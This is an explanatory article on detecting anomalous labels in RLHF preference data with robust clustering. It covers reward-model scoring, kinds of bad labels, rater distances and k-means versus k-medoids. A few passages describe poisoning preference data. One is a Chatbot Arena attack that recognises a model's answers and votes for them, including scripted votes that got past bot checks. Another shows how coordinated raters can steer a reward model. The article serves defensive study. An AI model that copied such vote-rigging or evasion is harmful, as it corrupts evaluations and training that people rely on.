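# Robust clustering of human preference data to detect anomalous labels

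## Preference labels, reward models and kinds of bad label

Robust clustering of preference data is a way to look for bad labels among the human judgments that developers use to train language models. It groups similar raters, or similar judgments, using methods that a few extreme cases cannot easily distort. Any that fit no group, or that form a suspicious group of their own, are then checked more closely.

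In a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. The record of each comparison is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Mistakes in the labels can therefore distort the scores and, in turn, the finished language model.

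### From comparisons to scores

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure, in which a language model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks one. Some projects ask raters for more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people from a pool of more than 6,400 independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, which ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and gave their reasons in a sentence or two.

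To connect scores with labels, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The reward margin is the score of the answer that the rater marked as preferred minus the score of the other. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the label.

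Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises the sum, over all labels, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each label. In the example, a label for A adds 0.31 to the sum and a label for B adds 1.31. Each label pulls on the score difference with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave it, so the label for B pulls at 0.73 and the label for A at 0.27. When the scores differ by 3, a label that contradicts them pulls about twenty times as hard as one that agrees with them. The pull of a single label never exceeds 1, however wrong the label is, so it takes many bad labels to do serious damage.

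### Why numbers count

The sum includes no information about who gave each label. A rater who gave 500 of 10,000 labels contributes 5% of its terms, and one who gave 20 contributes 0.2%, no matter how carefully each of them worked.

If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, the best-fitting score difference is ln(70/30), or 0.85 in favour of A. Adding 50 labels for B makes the count 70 to 80 and the difference −0.13, so B now scores higher. The result is the same whether one prolific rater supplied the 50 labels over many similar pairs or 50 accounts coordinated to supply one each.

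*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this pooling as the typical practice, although newer work challenges it. Pooling also makes it hard to trace bad labels to the rater who made them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies mix one rater's labels with other people's and often with machine-made data, so they can infer almost nothing about any one rater from the quality of the finished model.

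On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots, and the site ranks the chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, altered a released set of 55,000 votes. When they made 10% of the votes random, two of the three chatbots they followed moved by five places. When they instead turned 10% into votes for one of the three, that chatbot rose by at least four places, whichever one they chose. The effects may not be the same size for a reward model, which scores free text rather than ranking 64 fixed competitors.

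### Five sources of an unusual label

An anomalous label is one that does not fit the pattern of the rest, whatever the cause. A corrupted label is defined more narrowly, as one that differs from the judgment the rater would make on careful and honest reflection. Most of the difficulty lies in telling the two apart, so it helps to consider the causes separately.

**Slips** are mistakes by a reliable rater, who clicks the wrong side or misses a false statement in a long answer. They affect individual labels and have little effect on the rater's overall record. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts logical inconsistency as annotation error and distinguishes it from cases where raters agree on which answer is better but grade the answers differently.

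**Careless answering.** Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If a share p of careful people would choose A, this rater chooses A with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2. When η is 0.8 and p is 0.9, that probability is 0.82. On a close pair, where p is 0.55, it is 0.54, which is too close to p to tell the rater from a careful one. Carelessness therefore shows only over a rater's whole record, and only if the record includes enough clear-cut pairs. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check some 100 to 500 labels per rater to identify careless raters reasonably reliably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

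In **systematic reversal**, a rater reads the scale backwards and marks the worse answer every time. The labels are wrong but still informative, because flipping them recovers the rater's preferences. Software can cause a similar fault across a whole dataset. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by the language model GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Manual inspection revealed the bug months after release.

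**Deliberate steering** is labelling done to change the score. Zhao and colleagues described an attack in which a developer recognises their own chatbot's answers from its word probabilities and votes for them. The method identified between 91% and 100% of the answers from three test models. In October 2024 the researchers also got 100 scripted votes past the live site's bot checks, making every vote a tie to avoid spoiling the data. One rater or a group can steer the score, and they may do so on only one topic while labelling everything else as other raters would.

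**Honest disagreement.** Careful people often want different things from an answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments in two datasets and found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples of these contested pairs, over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and even there raters may have weighed a mistake differently. Experts also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. This kind of disagreement can appear on one pair or across a whole group of raters with a shared outlook.

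The table compares the five for a pair on which 90% of careful people would choose A. Its rates are illustrative.

| Source | Level at which it shows | Chance that the rater marks A |
|---|---|---|
| Slips on 5% of labels | Label | 0.86 |
| Coin tosses on 20% of labels | Rater | 0.82 |
| Reversed scale | Rater, or a whole dataset after a software fault | 0.10 |
| Steering towards B | Rater or group | 0 on the target topic, 0.90 elsewhere |
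| Honest minority view | Label or group | Set by the minority's own view, say 0.20 |

Ranking raters by their distance from the majority puts honest raters with minority preferences close to a rater who reversed the scale, and much further out than one who answers at random on every fifth pair. Low agreement between raters is no better as a test for bad labels. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer-science students to grade answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time, and the students' agreement was barely above chance on most criteria.

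### How often raters agree

Wang and colleagues quote two agreement rates from 2022: about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and two equally reliable raters judged independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater erred on about 16% of pairs, not 27%, and 63% agreement would mean about 25%, not 37%.

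The common estimate that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled it from earlier work. A pair counts as noisy if its label disagrees with a reference such as an expert's choice. Most of the figures it compiled are for labels from reward models or AI judges, and the only one for human raters is 19 to 37%.

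Raw agreement is no higher in newer studies. Wu had 50 online participants judge pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed attention checks agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports 58% agreement between experts who compared research reports, but on only ten pairs. These tasks are hard and subjective, and part of the disagreement may come from raters who have no settled preference to report, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues.

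Curated datasets show much higher agreement, partly because their curators filter out disagreement. NVIDIA reports agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. For helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept only the three most agreeing judgments per item and added further human review. The successor dataset reaches 0.890. Wang and colleagues again kept the three closest judgments, and they discarded any pair for which those three still differed by more than two steps. The 0.890 figure therefore covers only the judgments that remained after filtering, which removes honest disagreement as well as careless labels. When Zhang and colleagues restored the missing judgments in HelpSteer2, kappa for the preferences was 0.389.

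Automatic estimates vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable label errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. Nobody verified that the flagged labels were wrong. An error rate of 48% would make SHP's labels hardly better than coin tosses, so it seems likelier that many of the flags fall on pairs with no clear winner.

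### What noise does to the trained model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of label errors by adding them at known rates. They treated a large model's scores as the truth, corrupted some of the labels derived from them, and trained a small language model (770 million parameters) on the result. They then counted how often its answers beat those it gave before this training. Below 30% noise, raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, so the often-quoted loss of 30 points applies only to this upper range.

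Random errors mostly did even less harm in later experiments with other models and measures. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.843 on a standard test without added noise. It scored between 0.808 and 0.846 with systematic shifts in the graded labels, and random label noise lowered its score gradually.

The type of label noise can matter as well as its rate. Gao and colleagues concluded that only the rate matters, but none of the three types they tried followed a visible feature of the answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on the length of the answers, using a common training method called direct preference optimisation. When 10% of labels were flipped at random, the model's accuracy at telling better answers from worse fell from 63.3% to 62.3%. With length-dependent flips at the same rate,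 it fell to 51.7%. Random errors partly cancel, whereas errors tied to length can teach the model a false rule. A group of raters with a common aim would also produce errors that follow a pattern.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu flipped 30% of labels, once on the pairs with the largest reward margins and once on those with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. This makes harmful errors harder to find, because mistakes are easiest to notice on large-margin pairs, where they do less damage. The usual accuracy check is also a weak indicator of label errors, since accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% random flips.

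### The task for clustering

Clustering starts with a distance, a number that measures how different two things are. If two raters judged the same 100 pairs and chose differently on 30, their distance could be 0.30. A cluster is a group of points that are closer to one another than to the rest, and an outlier is a point far from every cluster. A flag marks a label or rater for review or different treatment, but does not establish that either is wrong.

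Anomaly detection should flag corrupted labels without discarding honest disagreement, so searching for outliers is not enough. Raters who coordinate to skew the labels form a cluster, but so do honest raters who share a minority taste. A lone outlier may be careless, or may be the only rater in the pool with a certain background. An occasional mistake barely changes a rater's position, so finding it requires comparing individual labels as well as raters.

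## Turning labels and reward scores into points to compare

Before clustering, an analyst must decide what each point represents and which numbers describe it. Both choices limit the kinds of bad labels that clustering can reveal.

### Raters, comparisons or scores

If each point represents a rater, clustering can reveal habits that persist across a rater's labels, such as labeling at random, reversing the scale, consistently steering the labels, or holding a minority preference that other raters share. It cannot find occasional mistakes, because they barely move the rater's point. Steering on a single topic is also easy to miss when a rater has many labels, unless the analyst creates a separate point for each rater on each topic.

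If each point is a single comparison, an accidental mislabel can stand out because it differs from the labels on similar pairs. A batch of errors tied to a visible feature, such as length, can also stand out. But the points don't record who labeled them, so a careless rater's mistakes look like unrelated accidents until someone counts them by rater.

Points can also be the outputs of reward models, which expose labels that contradict what a model learned from the rest of the data. This approach can miss errors that are common enough for the model to learn. A reward model trained on the faulty UltraFeedback ratings could have learned the scoring bug and given many of the wrong labels a clearly positive margin.

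### Four ways to describe a rater

The most direct way to describe a rater is to list their votes, with one coordinate per pair and a blank for each pair the rater did not judge. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, arranged labels this way in work on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They measured agreement between every two annotators on the texts both had labelled, mostly with Cohen's kappa, and used one minus the agreement as the distance. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, this sorted eleven annotators into groups of three, three and five. The method needs only votes and anonymous identifiers, but it cannot give a distance between two annotators who labelled no text in common.

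The other three descriptions use features of the answers, which may be readable properties, such as length or politeness, or a language model's internal numbers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used all three as baselines for PREC, its method of grouping users. The simulated users marked single clips of robot motion as good or bad, but the calculations can also be applied to pairs of answers.

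The simplest way to turn a rater's labels into a point is to subtract the average features of the outputs they rejected from the average features of those they preferred. Suppose the preferred answers average 0.7 for detail and 0.5 for politeness, and the rejected ones average 0.4 and 0.5. The rater's point is then (0.3, 0). Random choices cancel out on average, so a rater with the same taste who chooses at random on 20% of pairs gets a point near (0.24, 0). One who reverses the scale gets (−0.3, 0). The vector's direction reflects the rater's taste, and its length partly reflects how carefully they label. But a careful rater also gets a short vector if the answers in each pair happened to differ little in detail.

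A logistic regression corrects for the pairs that each rater received. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score difference with a weighted sum of feature differences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·(φ_A − φ_B))

Here φ_A and φ_B list the features of the two answers, and w holds one weight per feature. The weights that best fit a rater's choices become that rater's point. For example, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses 20 comparisons per simulated annotator to estimate a weight for each of six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty.

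With so few labels, the fit needs regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose a rater judges 20 pairs in which one answer is one unit longer, and always picks the longer one. Increasing the weight on length always makes these choices more probable, so no finite weight is best. With a penalty of half the squared weight, the best weight is 2.13. If the rater had picked the shorter answer twice, the weight would be 2.20 without the penalty and 1.54 with it. The penalty also pulls the weights of raters with few labels towards zero. A rater who always picks the longer answer gets a weight of 1.18 after five labels and 3.36 after 100, so two raters with the same habit can get very different weights.

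The last way to describe a rater is by a profile of predicted scores. The analyst trains a small model on each rater's labels, has every model score the same set of outputs, and uses each model's list of scores as that rater's point. The analyst can then compare two raters entry by entry, even if they never judged the same pair. But the entries are predictions, and a model trained on a few dozen labels may predict badly. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results of their baselines to these unreliable individual estimates, and a later section gives the measurements.

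Fitting all raters together helps when labels are scarce. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) learn a vector for each rater that combines a part common to everyone with a personal offset. A rater with no history gets only the common part. The offsets can serve as points for clustering, but their coordinates have no readable meaning, which makes it harder to explain why two raters are in the same cluster.

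### Describing a single comparison

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a language model, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, describe a comparison by subtracting one embedding from another:

z = φ(preferred answer) − φ(rejected answer)

Swapping the label turns z into −z, so a wrong label puts the comparison exactly opposite its proper place.

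These differences capture more than one kind of preference. Luo and colleagues took about 550,000 comparisons, found the directions in which z varied most, and tried each direction as a scoring rule. With features from a reward model of two billion parameters, scoring along one direction gave the right answer the higher score in 96% of test pairs about humour, against 69% for an ordinary reward model built on the same features. They report the best of 100 directions for each quality, which inflates the accuracy, but a useless direction would be unlikely to reach 96% on more than 80 pairs by chance. Clusters of z may therefore reflect different reasons for preferring an answer, and a small cluster need not consist of errors.

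Clustering the answers themselves is less promising. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the internal activations of preferred and rejected answers mostly overlapped, although the two groups had clearly different centres. The gap between the centres was smaller on HH-RLHF, and shuffling the labels eliminated it.

The reward margin reduces a comparison to one number. If a reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, the margin is w·z, which measures how far z points in the direction the model rewards.

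Using several reward models shows how consistent the margin is for each comparison. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different orders and described each comparison by the mean and standard deviation of its ten margins. When asked how to study for a test, one rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean margin was −5.86 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the models consistently scored the advice higher, which suggests the label was wrong. A comparison of two near-identical questions about a running routine had a mean margin of 0.003. The mean margin was 9.16 for a refusal to reveal a singer's home address compared with an answer that gave it.

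About a quarter of the training comparisons had a negative mean. To check how informative the means were, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest means, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models, so these results support the measure but do not prove that the low-scoring labels are wrong. A negative margin can also reflect a minority opinion rather than an error, because a sufficiently flexible model trained on pooled labels reproduces the split in annotators' votes, as Li and colleagues prove.

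These vectors need to contain margins rather than raw scores because the Bradley-Terry model constrains only differences between scores. As *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out, adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 7 and 6, both give a margin of 1, so they agree completely. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) uses this to test whether models really disagree. If ten models differed only by constant shifts, their margins would be identical, so any spread in the margins is real disagreement.

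Final margins may not show how a model arrived at them. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes each comparison by its average training loss, how much that loss varied between rounds of training, and how often the model predicted the label. Comparisons with high loss and low accuracy appeared to be mislabeled. A separate group had strongly fluctuating loss and near-random predictions, and inspection showed that it included many pairs that people also find hard to tell apart. The paper warns that every margin-based description is circular, because the model used to check the labels was trained on those same labels and tends to score the errors it has learned as correct.

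### Matching the distance to the description

Suppose two raters judge the same eight pairs.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | A | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Rater 2 | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | A |

The Hamming distance is the share of common pairs on which the votes differ. These raters differ on pairs 3 and 8, so their distance is 2/8, or 0.25.

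The correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, each rater's average vote is 0.25, and the product of the two raters' votes averages 0.5. The correlation is (0.5 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.47, which gives a distance of 0.53.

Correlation is flawed here because it depends on which answer is named A, and that choice is arbitrary. If the analyst swaps the names on pairs 4 and 6, where both raters chose B, each rater's average becomes 0.75. The correlation drops to −0.14 and the distance rises to 1.14, although neither rater has changed a judgment. Cohen's kappa also drops, from 0.47 to −0.14. Kappa suits the labels of Belay and colleagues because "hate" means the same thing on every text, whereas the meaning of "answer A" changes from pair to pair. The Hamming distance stays at 0.25 however the answers are named.

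Even like-minded raters are some distance apart, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases. In that small sample, the Hamming distance between first and repeated choices is 0.32. Two raters with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would be equally far apart, and a rater who tosses a coin on every pair would be only a little further away, at 0.50.

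Some projects have raters rank several outputs. Kendall's tau for two rankings is the number of output pairs they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of four outputs differ only in the order of the middle two, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The share of mismatched pairs, here 1/6, serves as the distance, which is a Hamming distance over all the pairwise comparisons that a ranking implies. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) uses tau, together with Spearman's rho (a correlation of ranks), to compare automated judges with a consensus of four human annotators.

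Euclidean (straight-line) distance suits feature differences and fitted weights when their size matters. When only direction matters, it is better to scale every vector to length one first. *GAW-PO* (2026) does this with a different kind of vector, the change that training on a comparison's preferred answer would make to the model's parameters. The scaling keeps a few examples with large changes from dominating the clusters.

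| Description | Distance | Range | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on shared pairs | Hamming | 0 to 1 | Strength of preference |
| Rankings of outputs | Kendall | 0 to 1 | Gaps between ranks |
| Profiles of predicted scores | Correlation | 0 to 2 | Each rater's shift and stretch |
| Mean feature differences, fitted weights, embedding differences | Euclidean | No general limit | Nothing |
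| The same, at length one | Euclidean | 0 to 2 | Strength of the pattern |
| Margins from several models | Euclidean | No limit | Constant shifts in scores |

The choice of distance also restricts the choice of algorithm. *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids* (Lenssen and Schubert, 2023) explains that k-medoids works with any distance, whereas k-means works only with squared Euclidean distance and a few related distances.

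### Raters who share few pairs

Large projects divide the work among many raters, so each rater judges only a small share of the data. If each of the 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* received four judgments, its 6,400 raters would average only 25 each. If the pairs were also assigned evenly and at random, any two raters would have only about a 1 in 64 chance of sharing a pair. Contributions are often uneven too. Belay and colleagues note that annotators of the GoEmotions dataset labelled between 3 and 4,800 texts each.

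Distances between raters are mostly noise when they are based on only a few shared pairs. With five shared pairs, two like-minded raters whose true distance is 0.32 will disagree on three or more 19% of the time. A rater who labels at random will disagree with a careful rater on at most one of the five about as often.

The cleanest remedy is to have every rater judge a common set of pairs. With 6,400 raters, 50 such pairs would require 320,000 judgments, twice the estimated size of the whole dataset. An attacker who recognises the common pairs can also label them honestly to avoid detection.

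A simpler option is to blend each observed distance with a typical one, as if the two raters had also judged, for example, 20 imaginary pairs at a distance of 0.32. Three disagreements on five real pairs then give a distance of 0.38 instead of 0.60. However, raters with little overlap always look ordinary under this method, so a few bad labels from a new account go undetected.

Leaving the missing distances blank is risky. Lenssen and Schubert have a version of k-medoids that works with missing distances, but they developed it for placing electrical substations, where a missing distance means that two places are too far apart to connect. When the distance between two raters is missing, we don't know how far apart they are. An algorithm that treats the distance as large would group raters by the batch of work they received.

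Feature-based descriptions avoid the overlap problem because they don't require raters to have labeled the same pairs, but the result depends on which features are used. If raters differ in how much they care about factual accuracy and no feature captures it, the descriptions won't show that difference.

### Different uses of the scale

On a graded scale, one rater may use "much better" freely while another with the same opinions rarely goes beyond "slightly better". Scoring habits also differ, both by a shift (a harsh rater scores everything lower) and by a scale factor (a cautious rater uses a narrower range).

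Rescaling each rater's scores to a common range can make raters who agree appear to disagree when they score different items. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that corrections of this kind, which look at one rater at a time, cannot reliably recover even a unanimous opinion in that case. In the paper's example, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The first rater shifts the true scores down by one, so the first three items get −3, −2 and 0. The second rater doubles the true scores and adds two, so the last three items get 0, 4 and 6. The raters agree perfectly, but if each rater's scores are stretched to run from 0 to 1, the second item gets 0.33 from the first rater and 0 from the second, and the third item gets 1 and 0.67.

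The solution is to scale raters against each other using items that both scored. Here the two shared items are 2 points apart for one rater and 4 for the other, so the second rater's scale is stretched by a factor of two. This method again depends on overlap between raters, who must share at least two items with different scores. With only two shared items, any scoring error distorts the estimated scale factor.

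A cruder remedy for preference labels is to keep only the side that the rater chose. This removes the stretch but also discards the strength of preference, so weak choices add as much to the distance as strong ones. That strength carries some useful information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on "much better" choices because "slightly better" ones were much less consistent when repeated.

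### Embeddings that sort by topic

Embeddings capture many features of a text, and judgment is a small part of what they capture. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) clustered summaries of US congressional bills together with senators' tweets. Many clusters contained mainly summaries or mainly tweets, even where both dealt with immigration. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) identifies an even harder case, in which two arguments take opposite stances on the same claim but share most of their words. Pairs of answers to one prompt are often like this. Clustering answers by embedding is therefore likely to group them by topic, such as cooking or code, with good and bad labels mixed in each group.

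Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred answer's removes much of the information about topic. Some remains because pairs about code tend to differ in correctness, while pairs of condolence letters tend to differ in tone.

Fan and colleagues remove such traces with LEACE, a method that makes the smallest linear change to the embeddings that stops any linear classifier from predicting a given attribute better than by guessing. When they clustered bills and newspaper articles by policy area, this raised the average purity of the clusters (the share of documents that belong to their cluster's main category) for all ten models they tried, and from 0.38 to 0.55 for one of them. They warn that the change can also distort the remaining meaning if that meaning correlates with the attribute.

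LEACE needs labels for the attribute it removes, which a preference dataset may lack. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with k-means clusters. The clusters worked as well as the true labels on Swiss court summaries in three languages. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, they left more of the source detectable than the true labels did. More flexible classifiers could sometimes recover the attribute even when linear ones could not.

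Erasing topic with LEACE can hide bad labels, because LEACE makes the average embedding the same for every topic. If a group of raters steers the labels on one topic, the average of z on that topic shifts, and applying LEACE to the labelled differences would erase that shift. It is safer to fit the erasure on the answers alone, before using the labels, and take the labelled differences afterwards. An analyst can also cluster each topic separately, which distorts nothing but leaves fewer labels in each analysis.

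### How far one rater can lie from the rest

Each vote is +1 or −1 whatever the rater's motives, so in a cluster of 20 raters, changing one person's votes moves the average on any pair by at most 0.1. A rater who disagrees with everyone on every pair is at a Hamming distance of 1 from them, the maximum possible.

Fitted weights, raw scores and margins have no such limit. If 19 raters have weights near 2 for length and one has a weight of 200, perhaps because of a badly regularised fit, the average is about 12, which is far from every rater's weight. Regularisation shrinks fitted weights, but they can still grow with the number of labels and the size of the features.

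A single extreme score can still dominate a bounded distance if the scores themselves are unbounded. Suppose two raters score five outputs as 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 and 4, 3, 2, 1, 100. Their Pearson correlation is 0.999, even though they rank the first four outputs in opposite order, because the last output dominates the calculation. Spearman's rho, which uses only ranks, is 0.

Several transformations limit how large a value can be, and each loses some information. Converting margins to probabilities makes margins of 5 and 9 almost indistinguishable. Clipping, which Allouah and colleagues build into their voting method, moves every score outside a chosen band to the nearest edge of the band, so the result depends on the band's width. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records only whether each of a group of features is active in the preferred answer, the rejected one or both, so the resulting difference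 always lies between −1 and 1. The paper uses this version for its statistical tests and a second version, which keeps the intensity, for inspecting single examples.

With binary votes, averages can cope with a single extreme rater, and the main danger is many raters voting together. In the cluster of 20, eight coordinated raters can move the average vote on a pair from 1 to 0.2, and eleven can make it negative. With fitted weights, raw scores or margins, a single point can move a cluster's centre anywhere, so the clustering method itself has to limit the influence of extreme points.

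## Grouping raters around means and around medoids

K-means and k-medoids are two widely used ways to cluster points such as raters. In both, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the method gives each cluster a centre and assigns every rater to the cluster with the nearest centre. The centre is the average of the cluster's members (the centroid) in k-means, and the member with the smallest total distance to the others (the medoid) in k-medoids. The choice of centre affects how much one extreme rater can distort the clusters.

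Suppose seven raters have fitted weights for answer length of 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 and x. The first three care little about length and the next three care a lot. The seventh weight, x, is much larger, perhaps because of a bad fit or because that rater always picks the longer answer to steer the reward model. With k = 2, an analyst would want the first three raters in one cluster and the other four in the second.

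### How k-means works

K-means looks for the centroids m_j and clusters C_j that make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ_j Σ_(i in C_j) ‖x_i − m_j‖²

Here x_i is the point for rater i, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Seven raters can form two clusters in 63 ways, but 100 raters can do so in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, so a program can't try them all.

Most programs use Lloyd's algorithm, which Vouros, Langdell and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison Between Stochastic and Deterministic Centroid Initialisation for K-Means Variations*, describe as the standard version in Python and MATLAB. It begins with k starting centroids and alternates two steps:

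1. Assign each rater to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the raters assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the total, so the algorithm eventually stops. But it may stop at a grouping that no single step improves, even though a better one exists.

The example shows this at x = 30. If the centroids start at 2 and 12, the first step gives the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13, 30}, whose averages are 2 and 16.5. The rater at 11 is still closer to 16.5 than to 2, so no rater changes cluster, and the total is 247. If the centroids start at 3 and 30, the first six raters all join the lower centroid, which moves to 7, the rater at 30 stays alone, and the total is 154. The second result is better by the k-means standard, even though it merges two groups with opposite tastes and gives one rater a whole cluster.

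Analysts commonly run k-means from many random starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total squared distance. Here, using more starts makes them more likely to choose the wrong groups.

### How k-medoids works

K-medoids minimises a similar total, but it doesn't square the distances, and each centre m_j must be one of the raters:

total = Σ_j Σ_(i in C_j) d(x_i, m_j)

The usual algorithm is Partitioning Around Medoids, or PAM. Its build phase picks the rater with the smallest total distance to everyone else, then keeps adding the rater who most reduces the total distance from raters to their nearest medoids, until there are k medoids. Its swap phase tries replacing each medoid with each non-medoid rater, makes the best replacement, and repeats until no swap lowers that total.

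At x = 30, the build phase starts with the rater at 11, whose distances to the others add up to 49. It then adds the rater at 2, which lowers the total to 24, more than any other choice would. The swap phase replaces 11 with 12, which lowers the total to 22, and no further swap improves it. The resulting clusters are the two real groups, with x in the upper one. At x = 60, the build phase again starts with 11 but then adds x, and no swap reverses that choice, because leaving x at a distance of 49 would add more to the total than leaving the three lower raters at distances of 8 to 10.

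Some programs instead work like Lloyd's algorithm, alternating between assigning each rater to the nearest medoid and choosing a new medoid within each cluster. Lenssen and Schubert report that several studies found this worse than swapping, so an analyst who uses a "k-medoids" function should check which version it runs.

PAM needs the distance between every pair of raters. The pool behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 6,400 raters, so PAM would need about 20 million distances, which an ordinary computer can store. With five clusters, finding the best swap takes about 200 million small calculations, while one pass of Lloyd's algorithm makes 32,000 comparisons between raters and centroids. A newer version, FasterPAM, starts from random medoids, makes the first swap that helps instead of searching for the best, and shares calculations between medoids. Its running time per round no longer grows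 with the number of clusters, but it still grows with the square of the number of raters.

Storing the distance between every pair of points becomes impractical when each point is a comparison. The 550,000 comparisons that Luo and colleagues used would require about 150 billion distances, or 1.2 terabytes at eight bytes each. An analyst could find medoids in a random sample and assign the remaining comparisons to them, but the sample might miss a small cluster.

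K-medians lies between k-means and k-medoids. It measures distance by adding up the differences on each feature. Its centre is the median of each feature taken separately, so it may not match any real rater. For example, if three raters have weights for length and politeness of (0, 4), (4, 10) and (10, 0), the centre is (4, 4), which matches none of them. With a single feature, as in the seven-rater example, k-medians and k-medoids give the same totals.

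### When one rater takes a whole cluster

The table compares the two plausible groupings for the seven raters.

| x | Method | Total if x joins the upper group | Total if x is alone and the groups merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | k-means | 247 | 154 |
| 30 | k-medoids | 22 | 30 |
| 60 | k-means | 1,732 | 154 |
| 60 | k-medoids | 52 | 30 |

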